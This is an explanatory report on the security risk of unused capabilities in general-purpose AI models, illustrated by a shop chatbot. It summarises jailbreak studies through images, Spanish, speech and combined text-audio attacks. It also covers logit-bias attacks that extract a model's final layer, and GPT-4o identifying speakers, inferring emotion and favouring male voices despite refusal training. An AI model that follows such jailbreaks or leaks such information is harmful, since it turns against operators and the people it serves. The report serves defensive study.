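# Securing the unused capabilities of general-purpose AI models

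## What unused capabilities are and why they matter for security

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained system that can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, translating, summarising documents, describing pictures and writing software. Most companies that build a product on such a model do not train it themselves. They rent access to a finished model from its developer through an application programming interface (API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another), or download one and run it themselves, and build a much narrower product on it. The model keeps its other abilities. An *unused capability* is something a deployed model can do that the product built on it does not need, or needs only rarely or for a few users.

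Suppose a shop runs a customer-support chatbot designed only to answer typed questions about deliveries, returns and warranties with text replies. The underlying model can also process images and speech, write code, and call tools, which means sending commands to other software such as a booking system or a database. It handles dozens of languages and contains a fair amount of chemistry knowledge. The shop didn't ask for these extra capabilities and probably has no list of them.

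Someone attacking the shop may be able to use any of these spare abilities. A system's *attack surface* is all the points where an attacker can send it input, get output from it or make it act. Customers need only the text box to reach the chatbot. If the shop's connection to the model also accepts image files, the attack surface is larger, even if no honest customer ever sends one.

### Least privilege and least functionality

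Two old rules of computer security apply to the shop's position. One is *least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. Under this rule, each program and each user gets only the access that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was to limit damage, since a program that goes wrong or falls into the wrong hands can misuse only the access it has.

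*Least functionality* is a related rule that limits features. It is control CM-7 in SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. An organisation that follows CM-7 configures each system to offer only the functions it needs, and disables, removes or restricts the rest. For the shop, least privilege means that the chatbot can look up an order but cannot change its price, while least functionality means that it does not accept images at all.

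NIST has begun to adapt the catalogue to AI, and has so far done more on least privilege than on least functionality. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is a draft outline for predictive models, which classify or forecast. The outline applies least privilege to the access rights of "users, services, models, and pipelines", so the model itself counts as a holder of rights. The outline does not list CM-7, the least-functionality control, though NIST marks the list as incomplete and assumes that organisations already apply its ordinary baseline of controls. The project now has a new name, because a September 2026 executive order tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". On 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered a concept paper and the predictive outline.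 The volume on language-model assistants, which would cover the shop's chatbot, was still a proposal.

### What spare features have cost ordinary software

Heartbleed is probably the best-known case of harm from a feature that hardly anyone used. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, the free library that much of the web uses to encrypt its connections. In 2012 OpenSSL added Heartbeat, an extension that lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends a short message and states its length, and the other side sends the message back. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) explains that standard web encryption did not need this because the network protocol beneath it already does the same job.

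OpenSSL's code did not check the length stated in a Heartbeat request against the real one. An attacker who overstated it got back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and the server's private encryption keys. When the OpenSSL project disclosed the flaw in April 2014, between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were vulnerable. The range is wide because Durumeric and colleagues had to estimate the share afterwards. They got the upper figure by multiplying the share of encrypted sites that supported Heartbeat (60%) by the share of those that ran affected server software (91%). For the lower figure, they counted only sites on affected software that also offered protocol versions introduced in the same OpenSSL release as Heartbeat. At least 44 of the top 100 sites were vulnerable.

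The obvious remedy was to turn the extension off, but administrators couldn't do that in a configuration file. They had to recompile the library with a special flag, which was more work than installing the corrected version. Google and Akamai, which knew of the flaw before the public did, disabled Heartbeat despite the extra work, Google at least twelve days before the disclosure. OpenSSL later dropped the feature. Salz (2019), in *looks like the support for Heart beat extension is removed from openssl*, a reply on the project's mailing list, wrote that its intended use was "not very useful any more". But the feature still had a few users. A year later Kaliaperumal (2020), in *DTLS Heartbeat Removed in OpenSSL 1.1.1*, asked on the same list how to switch it back on.

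*Software debloating* aims to reduce any danger from spare features by automatically removing code that a program's user does not need. Researchers have worked on it for more than a decade, but the largest comparison of their tools had discouraging results. In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) ran ten tools on twenty programs, from small command-line utilities to the nginx web server. They distinguished code that no user will ever run from features that only some users need. The chatbot's spare abilities resemble those features, because other customers of the same model are paying for them.

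For each program, Brown and colleagues listed the features to keep and had each tool cut the rest. Tools that strip only never-called library code needed no list. They ran the original and trimmed programs on the same inputs and compared the outputs. A kept feature should give the same output in both versions, and a removed feature should not. Of 200 attempts, 26 (13%) passed. Ninety trimmed programs got as far as the comparison, but 25 of them crashed or produced errors, and another 39 still contained features that the tool should have removed. Stripping library code that a program never calls worked in 20 of 40 attempts. Removing features worked six times, five of them on the simplest programs. (The paper gives this as 6 of 180, though eight tools on twenty programs makes 160.) On the more complex programs, only 22% of attempts produced a program that could complete an ordinary performance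 test.

The gains were also small. Files generally got smaller, though two of the tools made them slightly larger. The other consistent benefit was that trimming moved or removed gadgets, the short fragments of a program's own code that an attacker strings together when defences prevent the injection of new code. In 109 of 136 trimmed programs, no gadget stayed at its old address, so an attack prepared for the original would fail against the trimmed copy. The tools made little difference to measures of how easily an attacker could build a new attack, and one of them left the four most complex programs with a more versatile set of gadgets than before. An earlier study, *Is Less Really More?* (2019), found the same problem with two tools. In every trial, at least 35% of the working gadgets left after trimming were new.

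Brown and colleagues built two of the ten tools themselves, and one of those failed on every program, which makes the discouraging result easier to believe. Their security measures count the code fragments available for an attack but not the flaws that disappear with the deleted code. A server without Heartbeat would have benefited from such a disappearance in 2014. Brown and colleagues argue that this benefit is largely luck. If a flaw is known, patching it usually takes less work than removing the code. If it is unknown, removal helps only if the flaw happens to be in the deleted part, and nobody can tell afterwards whether it was. That is fair, but it is more an argument about how to measure removal than a case against it. An operator who turns off an unneeded feature is betting on flaws that nobody has found yet. The bet is good when turning the feature off is easy and breaks nothing,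 but the debloating figures suggest that either condition is rarely met for features closely tied to the rest of a complex program.

### Why a model is harder to trim than a program

A model differs from a program in two respects that make the problem worse. First, nobody can write a full list of what a model can do. Inventories are hard even in ordinary software. After the discovery in 2021 of a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging component inside thousands of Java programs, organisations "scrambled to discover where they used Log4j" because they had no such list, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Administrators could at least search for Log4j by name, but a model's abilities have no such labels. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and tests cover only what somebody thought to try. The shop can therefore list its chatbot's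 input channels and tools, but not all of its skills.

Most safeguards restrict particular abilities and attacks that developers already know to be bad, but developers cannot anticipate them all. In *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks* (2025), a master's-level engineering thesis at MIT, Hernandez proposes that developers instead specify what the model should keep and turn everything else off by default. He calls this passive scoping and presents it as least privilege for models. A shop, for example, can describe deliveries, returns and warranties more easily than it can describe every other topic. However, this default also blocks reasonable questions that nobody foresaw. Hernandez built one version, a set of filters on the model's internal signals, and found it safer than prompt instructions or light retraining, with room for improvement.

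The other difference is how a model stores what it has learned. A program's features are in its code, and a feature often has its own files or functions that an engineer can delete. A neural network stores everything in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Largely the same weights are used when the chatbot gives a delivery date and when it writes a Python script, so there is usually no separate piece to remove. Many models that read images, however, have a distinct component that turns a picture into something the language part can process, and an operator who runs the model can leave that component out. Tools are also separate from the model. But the chemistry and programming skills have no such boundary, and how far anyone can separate one capability from the rest, in practice or even in theory, is a research question.

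This makes the debloating results look more worrying. Those engineers had source code, or at least a program they could trace step by step, and their attempts to remove features still failed in the great majority of cases.

### A new way in, or a larger gain

An unused capability can harm the shop by giving an attacker a new way in, as Heartbleed did. It can also increase what an attacker gains after getting in the ordinary way. A model has many capabilities of both kinds, and two terms for attacks on language models help distinguish them.

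A *jailbreak* is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do something its developer trained it to refuse or its operator configured it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions that someone plants in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and that the model then follows. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim in a prompt injection, as when a customer's chatbot reads a document containing planted instructions. Some official glossaries define prompt injection broadly enough to include jailbreaks.

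Suppose the shop's API connection also accepts images, which the chatbot doesn't need. The shop's filters inspect typed text, so an attacker may be able to put into an image what the filters would have caught as text. The unused image input gives attackers another way in. Now suppose the shop has disabled image input, but someone jailbreaks the chatbot through typed text, which the shop has to accept. The harm then depends on what the model can do. An attacker would gain little from a model that knew only about deliveries. A model that writes code may help them attack somebody else at the shop's expense, and one with access to the customer database may give away the shop's own records.

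The distinction matters because a remedy for one harm may not prevent the other. Blocking images doesn't stop a user from typing a request for malicious code, and an image could still lead a model that has been made worse at code to reveal a customer's address. Some capabilities cause both kinds of harm. For example, a chatbot that can read and send email can take in instructions planted in a message and send secrets out.

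Unused capabilities also differ in where they sit, and this largely determines who can close them.

| Kind of unused capability | In the shop's chatbot | Where someone can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Input channels and interface features | Image upload, speech input | In the API or the app, before anything reaches the model |
| Tools and permissions | A refund command, write access to the order database | In the accounts and connections around the model |
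| Knowledge and skills | Programming, chemistry, languages the shop does not serve | In the model's training or weights, or in filters on its requests and answers |

The usual measure for the tools in the middle row is *access scoping*, which means limiting the data, tools and actions that a model can reach, or the users who can reach a given capability. For knowledge and skills, the shop needs *capability restriction*, which is any measure that makes a model refuse to do, or become unable to do, what its deployment does not need. Closing a channel or withdrawing a permission is ordinary engineering, but restricting knowledge is harder because the capabilities the shop needs and those it doesn't share the same weights.

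### What official guidance asks for

The UK was early to address the problem in official guidance. Its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to follow it. Two of its provisions correspond roughly to the two old rules.

Under provision 2.6, on least privilege, developers and operators must ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems or data sources it interacts with "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". Provision 3.1.2 directly addresses unused capabilities by requiring developers to manage the security risks of models with "superfluous functionalities, where increased functionality leads to increased risk". Its example is a model that handles several *modalities* (kinds of input or output, such as text, images or audio) in a system that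 uses only one. The shop's chatbot fits this example. The shop probably also counts as a developer, since the definition includes businesses that create or adapt an AI system as well as those that train models.

Provision 3.1.2 uses the verb "manage", which is weaker than CM-7's instruction to disable or restrict. Provision 3.1.3 lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk. A shop that judged the danger from its open image channel to be small and left it open could plausibly claim to have followed the Code.

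The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a companion document that the government commissioned from the security architect Sotiropoulos, gives the practical advice. It goes further than the Code. Under provision 3.1.2, it recommends limiting a model's functions to those essential for the system's purpose, and it then gives four worked cases.

| Case | Advice under provision 3.1.2 |
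|---|---|
| An organisation builds a chatbot on a provider's API | Use guardrails or API blocking to disable or restrict unused abilities such as speech-to-text |
| A software company adapts an open model to detect payment fraud | Remove or disable unneeded features such as image processing; enable advanced ones only once their security implications are clear |
| A company sells access to its own multimodal model | Offer a text-only API separate from the multimodal one; offer fixed voices instead of voice cloning |
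| A small organisation releases an open model for legal and contract work | Build in safety measures that disable general-purpose use, and explain the restrictions to users |

The advice is harder to follow in some cases than in others, although all are presented in the same format. The provider in the third case can leave image input out of its text-only API, which gives every shop that buys that version a smaller attack surface without doing any work itself. The shop in the first case depends on its own filters and whatever switches its provider offers. The small organisation in the fourth case has to make a general model no longer general and then give it to strangers who can retrain it, and Sotiropoulos gives no method for doing so.

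The guide also has advice the shop can use immediately. Its section on threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) tells chatbot builders to include unused functions, and specifically to consider what an attacker could do by sending images to a model that the product uses only for language. On provision 2.6, the guide says that an AI system's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker may coerce them. It recommends listing every proposed connection with its permissions, and asking a security specialist what harm they could do with that access.

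The two provisions have since become part of a European standard. On 8 December 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which repeats both word for word. Provision 2.6 of the Code appears as provision 5.1.2-6, and provision 3.1.2 as provision 5.1.3-1.2. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

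None of the three documents supports either provision with a measurement. The percentages in the Code come from a public consultation and show only agreement, with 80% of respondents endorsing the government's plan and between 83% and 90% supporting each principle. Neither the guide's worked cases nor ETSI's text addresses whether blocking an unused modality prevents attacks, or how many legitimate requests a restriction turns away. The UK government concedes that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after all the controls are in place. The shop has to look to experiments for anything more exact.

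### How to read a test of a defence

Researchers usually report the results of such experiments as an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. If 30 of 100 jailbreak attempts get the chatbot to write malicious code, the rate is 30%. The rate depends heavily on which attacks the researchers choose, what they count as success and how many tries they count as one attempt. A low rate can also be misleading, because attackers can try again. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

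A defence that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate of false refusals has to be measured too. A *false refusal* is a legitimate request that a restriction blocks by mistake. For example, a customer asks how to kill the power to a frozen router, and the chatbot refuses because of the word "kill". In a shop with 5,000 messages a day, a false refusal rate of 1% turns away 50 customers daily. Brown and colleagues' side-by-side test of trimmed programs likewise checked both that the unwanted features were gone and that the wanted ones still worked. Many of the programs failed the second check, and a shop that looks only at attack success rates will miss that kind of failure.

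Test results also depend on who is attacking. Many tests replay a fixed collection of known attacks, which shows whether a defence stops those attacks. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. The attacker studies how the defence works and varies the approach until something gets through, as motivated attackers will do in practice. Someone who knows a filter is there may get past it within hours, even if it stops every attack in last year's collection. A low success rate under adaptive attack is therefore much more useful to the shop than an even lower rate against a fixed list.

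## Unused input channels and interface features

The shop's chatbot doesn't need image or speech inputs, and the API also has optional settings that the shop has probably never used. A provider can usually switch all of these off without retraining the model, so they are the easiest unused capabilities to remove. How much this improves the shop's security depends on what an attacker could do with them that they couldn't do by typing.

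### How a picture or a sound reaches the language model

A language model computes with numbers, so software must first convert its input into numbers. In the simple case of text, a program splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The model then processes this sequence of vectors.

Qwen2.5-Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an open "omni-model", which handles text, images and sound together. A recording has no tokens to look up, so the model converts the sound into vectors, as *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes. A feature extractor turns the sound wave into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how strong each pitch is at each moment. An audio encoder, a separate neural network, compresses the grid into a shorter series of vectors, and a projector converts these to the same length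 as the text vectors. The software puts them into the sequence beside the text vectors, and the language model reads the whole sequence as a single input. Images go through a similar process with an image encoder.

Developers typically train this connection in two stages. First they adjust only the encoder and projector, so that a spoken sentence produces vectors close to those the language model already processes as text. Then they train all the parts together on mixed material.

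A model may fail to refuse a harmful request that arrives as a picture. Developers teach refusal mostly with written examples, and the vectors an image encoder produces need not match those of any written sentence, so refusal training may have little effect on them. Encoders also have their own weaknesses. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that developers often train encoders separately on pictures or sounds alone, and that attacks designed for ordinary image classifiers, such as changes to pixels too small for a person to notice, can then mislead the whole model. Text gives an attacker less fine control, because the smallest change is a whole token.

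Less-used languages and unusual encodings raise a similar problem inside the text channel. A model learns dozens of languages from its training data, along with ciphers and odd spellings, and its developers will have written refusal examples for only some of them. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Yong, Menghini and Bach, which found that attack success rates rose dramatically when simple malicious prompts were translated from English into languages with little training data. The shop can't turn these inputs off as it can images, because every language and encoding comes in through the same text box.

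### Pictures and Spanish against four commercial models

Ford and colleagues tested whether pictures or a change of language make commercial models easier to jailbreak. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni. Their 363 attack scenarios came from 26 experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with a picture. Of the picture versions, 211 paired harmful text with a harmless image, 89 put the text inside the image, and 63 paired a harmful image with an innocent or ambiguous caption.

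Translators put all the prompts into Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language then rated every answer in that language for harm on a five-point scale, and any rating above the lowest counted as a successful attack. This is a low threshold, so the results are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model did something dangerous.

| Attack success rate | English, text only | English, with image | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with image |
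|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| All four | 28.8% | 26.7% | 23.1% | 22.6% |

Adding an image did not help the attackers on average. Across both languages, text-only attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time, and attacks combining text with an image succeeded 24.4% of the time. On Pixtral Large, the weakest model in English, adding an image made attacks less successful.

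Attacks were less successful overall in Spanish than in English, but Qwen Omni was more vulnerable in Spanish and replaced Pixtral Large as the weakest of the four models. The odds of success in Spanish were 0.45 times those in English for role-play prompts, but 1.58 times those in English for harmful images with innocent captions.

Ford and colleagues explain this by saying that safety training, which relies mainly on English feedback, leaves models sensitive to English rhetoric, whereas pictures work through a route that depends less on language. The difference between pictures and rhetoric looks real, since a more lenient Spanish panel would have shifted all the results in the same direction. The explanation is less convincing, because a model that has learned to refuse mainly in English should be easier, not harder, to get past with a Spanish role-play prompt. The prompts were also translations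 and may have lost some of their persuasive force, as Ford and colleagues partly concede. Whatever the mechanism, an operator who picks the safest model from English tests may pick the wrong one for Spanish-speaking customers.

### Typed attacks are often the strongest

Chen and colleagues compared text and audio jailbreaks, and their result weakens the case for closing channels. They applied three established text jailbreak methods to 100 kinds of misuse from JailbreakBench, a standard collection. They gave the resulting prompts to five omni-models, first as text and then converted to speech. They also tried four methods that other researchers had designed specifically for audio. Four of the models were open (two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and InteractiveOmni), and the fifth was a June 2025 preview of OpenAI's GPT-4o with audio.

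Their main measure is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, which depends on how specifically and convincingly an answer helps with the harmful request. The figures below are average scores across the five models, so 0.87 does not mean that 87% of attempts succeeded.

| Attack | Typed | Converted to speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
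| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |

On all five models, a typed attack produced the most harmful answers. The best two audio methods averaged 0.62, below all three text methods. One of those two hides harmful words by spelling them out letter by letter, so here too an unusual encoding did not beat ordinary typing. The other two audio methods, which don't need access to the text channel, scored only 0.23 and 0.24.

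For the shop, this means that attackers could still type if speech input were turned off. Typing works better for them than speech, so those who can type have little reason to use speech anyway.

Limiting a voice assistant to microphone input doesn't keep text attacks out, because an attacker can develop them on another model and read them aloud. To imitate such an attack, Chen and colleagues collected text prompts that had worked on Qwen3-Omni, converted them to speech and played them to the other four models. The spoken PAP prompts averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 and 0.27 for the two audio-only methods.

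Chen and colleagues explain mathematically why this works. Let P_text be the distribution of the model's internal representations of a set of typed prompts, and P_audio the distribution for the same prompts in speech. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. If the divergence between P_text and P_audio is at most δ, the probability of an unsafe answer can differ between speech and text by no more than √(δ/2). At δ = 2 this limit is 1, which rules nothing out, but it approaches zero as δ does.

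The measurements fit this reasonably well. For PAP on the larger Qwen2.5-Omni, the estimated divergence was 0.02, which limits the gap to 0.1, and the harmfulness scores were 0.84 for typed prompts and 0.75 for spoken ones. ReNeLLM prompts rely on detailed formatting that speech garbles. On the same model, their divergence was 3.33, and their score fell from 0.62 when typed to 0.36 when spoken. InteractiveOmni matches speech to text poorly, with divergences above 3 for all three methods, and PAP's score on it fell from 0.83 to 0.35.

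A second input channel, such as speech, can be unsafe in two opposite ways. If the model represents speech very differently from text, refusals learned from text may not carry over. If it represents them almost identically, refusals carry over, but so do the jailbreaks that work in text. Spoken requests with no jailbreak show slight evidence of the first problem. By a simple count of refusal phrases, the models failed to refuse 26% of them, compared with 10% of typed requests, though the answers were hardly more harmful. Chen and colleagues call the second problem the "alignment curse", and it should grow as developers get better at integrating modalities.

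### Attacks that use two channels at once

The case for closing an unused input channel is stronger when attackers can combine it with text. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, tested such combinations on four open models that accept speech: Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2 Audio, Gemma 3N and Qwen2.5-Omni. Their method, which needs full access to the model's weights, repeatedly adjusts a string of text and faint noise added to an audio clip, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to agree to a harmful request. Krishnan and colleagues tuned each attack on eight requests, tested it on 480 others, and used a separate safety model to judge whether it had worked.

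Text alone was enough against some models. A 16-token string succeeded 90.9% of the time on Qwen2 Audio and 59% on Qwen2.5-Omni, but on Gemma 3N even a string four times as long succeeded only 3.0% of the time. Audio alone was consistently weaker than text, which agrees with Chen and colleagues. Tuning both together raised the success rate to between 1.5 and 20 times that of a single channel. The most striking change was on Gemma 3N, which had resisted text almost completely and audio fairly well.

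A success rate can grow twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or less, so the largest multiples come from cases where the text defences were strongest. These multiples matter because they show that on a model like Gemma 3N, an open audio channel can undo most of the benefit of good text defences. Closing the audio channel on Qwen2 Audio would achieve little, since the text attack works anyway. A version of the attack that tunes the text first and then the audio took a quarter to a sixth of the computing time, and did nearly as well when the text string and the audio were long.

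An attacker can run this procedure against a shop that has downloaded an open model, because the attacker can download the same weights. If the shop's model is available only through an API, the attack would have to transfer from a different model, which Krishnan and colleagues did not test. Much less is known about audio than about images. Of the 65 studies whose details Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

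### What a voice gives away

Speech input can also cause harm when nobody jailbreaks the model, because a voice carries information about the speaker that a typed message does not. In *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, a position paper with experiments from Princeton University, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that products should therefore follow the principle of least privilege when handling speech.

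Voice systems can pass speech to a language model in two ways. A cascaded system first transcribes the speech with a speech recogniser, then passes only the transcript to the language model. Amazon's Alexa and ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way. An end-to-end system sends the sound through an encoder directly into the language model, so the model receives the pitch, accent and mood of the voice, and any background noise, as well as the words.

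He and colleagues tested what GPT-4o, an end-to-end model, could do with the extra information. OpenAI had trained it to refuse to identify people by voice. The researchers took recordings of twelve public figures from videos released after the model's training data ended, and cut 150 clips of 5 to 15 seconds for each person. They discarded every clip whose speaker GPT-4o could name from the transcript alone, then asked it to identify the speakers in the rest from the audio, taking a majority vote over five wordings of the instructions. The accuracy figures cover only the clips for which it gave an answer.

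| Speaker | Clips tested | Correct when it answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 31 | 100.0% | 16.1% |
| Kamala Harris | 131 | 72.1% | 6.9% |
| Grant Sanderson | 94 | 70.1% | 7.4% |
| Barack Obama | 92 | 64.4% | 2.2% |
| Vandana Shiva | 131 | 52.7% | 1.5% |
| Samuel Jackson | 123 | 49.2% | 2.4% |
| Andrew Ng | 130 | 43.7% | 3.1% |
| Billie Eilish | 105 | 42.6% | 10.5% |
| Nikki Glaser | 145 | 40.7% | 6.9% |
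| Fei-Fei Li | 130 | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| Jimmy Donaldson | 95 | 31.8% | 2.3% |
| Ocean Vuong | 139 | 11.5% | 6.5% |

The refusal training hardly worked. GPT-4o answered at least 84% of the time for every speaker, and simply rewording the request could get it to answer. All twelve people have hours of recordings online, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well it would recognise a customer of the shop. It presumably couldn't recognise the voice of someone known only to their family.

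A second test looked at whether the voice affected decisions when the prompt didn't ask about it. GPT-4o heard 43 synthetic voices, 20 male and 23 female, all speaking the same sentence about being a great construction worker, and had to recommend for or against promotion. It recommended 13 of the male voices (65%) and 8 of the female voices (34.8%). When the job was selling makeup, it recommended 9 male voices (45%) and 6 female voices (26%). The samples are small, and the second gap could easily be chance. The gap also did not appear in every task. GPT-4o recommended carpentry over housekeeping at similar rates for both groups, and it judged all 43 voices confident when asked to assess a presentation.

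The model could still distinguish male from female voices. When instructed to offer men a higher salary than women, it offered the salary set for the speaker's sex in 97.7% of cases. It refused every direct request to identify a speaker's sex, but answered with over 90% accuracy when the question was part of sorting rock climbers into divisions.

The emotion test used 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. The EU's AI Act prohibits inferring emotions in a workplace, with narrow exceptions, and the instructions told GPT-4o to refuse to do so. The request was clearly about a workplace, but GPT-4o refused only 43.1% of the time. When it answered, it correctly identified 84.6% of the happy clips and 48.3% of the angry ones, the latter no better than guessing between two answers. In another workplace scenario, it refused 86.8% of the time. It refused every time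 when given only transcripts.

None of this could have happened in the same way with a cascaded system, where the language model receives only a transcript from a speech recogniser. Two people who speak the same sentence produce the same transcript, so the model has no basis for answering them differently. It doesn't need to be trained to refuse, and no prompt can recover the voice. The recogniser still processes the voice, and the words themselves may reveal who is speaking, but the component that makes decisions and follows instructions no longer has the sensitive information carried by the voice.

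Some products need the sound itself. He and colleagues give the example of a language tutor that corrects pronunciation, which would be useless with only a transcript. They suggest that such a product might alter or remove the features that identify a speaker and keep the rest. The techniques for doing this come from work on anonymising recordings, and nobody had yet shown how well they would work with audio language models.

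### Token probabilities, logit bias and fine-tuning

An API also exposes features that most customers never use, including three that the shop's chatbot doesn't need. To choose the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Many APIs can return the probabilities of the top few tokens, which developers use to judge how sure the model is. Some also accept a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to a chosen token's score to make that token more or less likely. A third feature, fine-tuning, lets customers train a copy of the model further on their own examples.

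In 2024, two of these features together revealed part of several commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the shape of a model's last layer. That layer multiplies an internal vector of h numbers by a table of weights, W, to produce one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

logits = W × (internal vector)

The vocabulary size, l, is much larger than the length of the internal vector, h. In one open model, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096. Every list of logits is a combination of the same h columns of the output matrix W, whatever the prompt. If someone collects more than h complete lists, the later ones will be combinations of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives h, the width of the model, which developers often keep secret. The same lists also determine W, except for an unknown mixing of its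 columns.

No API returned complete lists of logits. But the API did return the probabilities of the top five tokens, and logit bias could push any token into that group. Comparing a token's probability with that of a fixed reference token revealed the difference between their original logits. Carlini and colleagues could repeat this for every token in the vocabulary to rebuild complete lists of relative logits, which were enough for the attack. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the exact width of five of its models. They extracted the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that extracting this layer from a version of GPT-3.5 would cost about $2,000, but did not try it.

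The practical damage was small, because one layer is a minor part of a model and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next. The attack mattered because it showed that two seemingly harmless features could reveal exact weights that a company had meant to keep secret. Every version of the attack needed logit bias, but it was about ten times cheaper when the API also returned probabilities.

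The providers responded by changing the interface. According to the project's web page, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Google made changes after a standard 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer noted that a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the probabilities that the API reported. The developer had been using the old behaviour to track the probabilities of particular tokens and asked for a workaround. OpenAI's help page still listed logit bias as available on supported models in 2026.

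*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which independently reported the same leak, argues that it doesn't need closing because customers can use it to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model. The paper also finds that the more effective protections either interfere with legitimate uses of logit bias or require an expensive change to the model's design.

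Later research shows that these interface features still leak information when providers limit them. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used logit bias without access to probabilities, observing only which token the model chose. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that this reveals the differences between logits, though with more queries. Chen and Gong also recovered the logits' absolute values, which probabilities alone cannot reveal because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Their method exploits rounding. Computers store logits with limited precision, and the gap between storable numbers doubles at each power of two. Just below 32 the gap is 2⁻¹⁹, and just above it is 2⁻¹⁸. A bias that pushes two close logits past such a boundary can change which of them is chosen after rounding, and whether it does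 depends on their absolute values.

Chen and Gong's method recovers a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries, assuming that the model always picks the highest-scoring token and that its scores stay the same between queries. The method worked on all 128 test inputs to a small Qwen model through each of three widely used serving programs, and in another experiment it helped to extract the last layer of a small model. Chen and Gong tested public models rather than a commercial service, where either assumption might fail.

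Limiting an API to the top few token probabilities doesn't hide much. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) shows that if the API returns true probabilities, the uncertainty about the full distribution is only as large as the total probability left out. If the top 20 tokens add up to 99%, for example, only 1% is missing. But according to the paper, knowing the distribution precisely is not the same as being able to copy the model's skills.

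Token probabilities can also reveal things about the input. In the Apple study *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three open models and asked each a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers to guess other facts about the picture from the logits for the first word of the answer. The logits for "yes" and "no" revealed little beyond things that affect the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. A larger set of top logits also revealed the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and to some degree what else was in the picture. Many leading APIs expose the top 20. This is a risk mainly when the person who sees the probabilities did not supply the picture, for example when a service promises to tell a third party only "yes" or "no" about a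 customer's photograph.

Fine-tuning gives a customer the most power of the three, because someone who can retrain a model can train it out of refusing. OpenAI is withdrawing the feature. According to its list of retirements, it announced on 7 May 2026 that it will restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. According to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new jobs until that date and can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying one. The customer who posted the email guessed that OpenAI's reason was financial. The change closes a route to removing safeguards, but it also removes a tool that some customers had built products on.

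### What each remedy removes and what it costs

An operator or provider can close these channels in four main ways.

| Remedy | What it removes | What survives | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only endpoint | Attacks through images and sound, alone or combined with text | Typed jailbreaks in any language or encoding | Customers who want to send a photo or speak |
| Blocking input types in the operator's own app | The same attacks, if every request goes through the app | Typed jailbreaks, and any route the block misses | The same customers |
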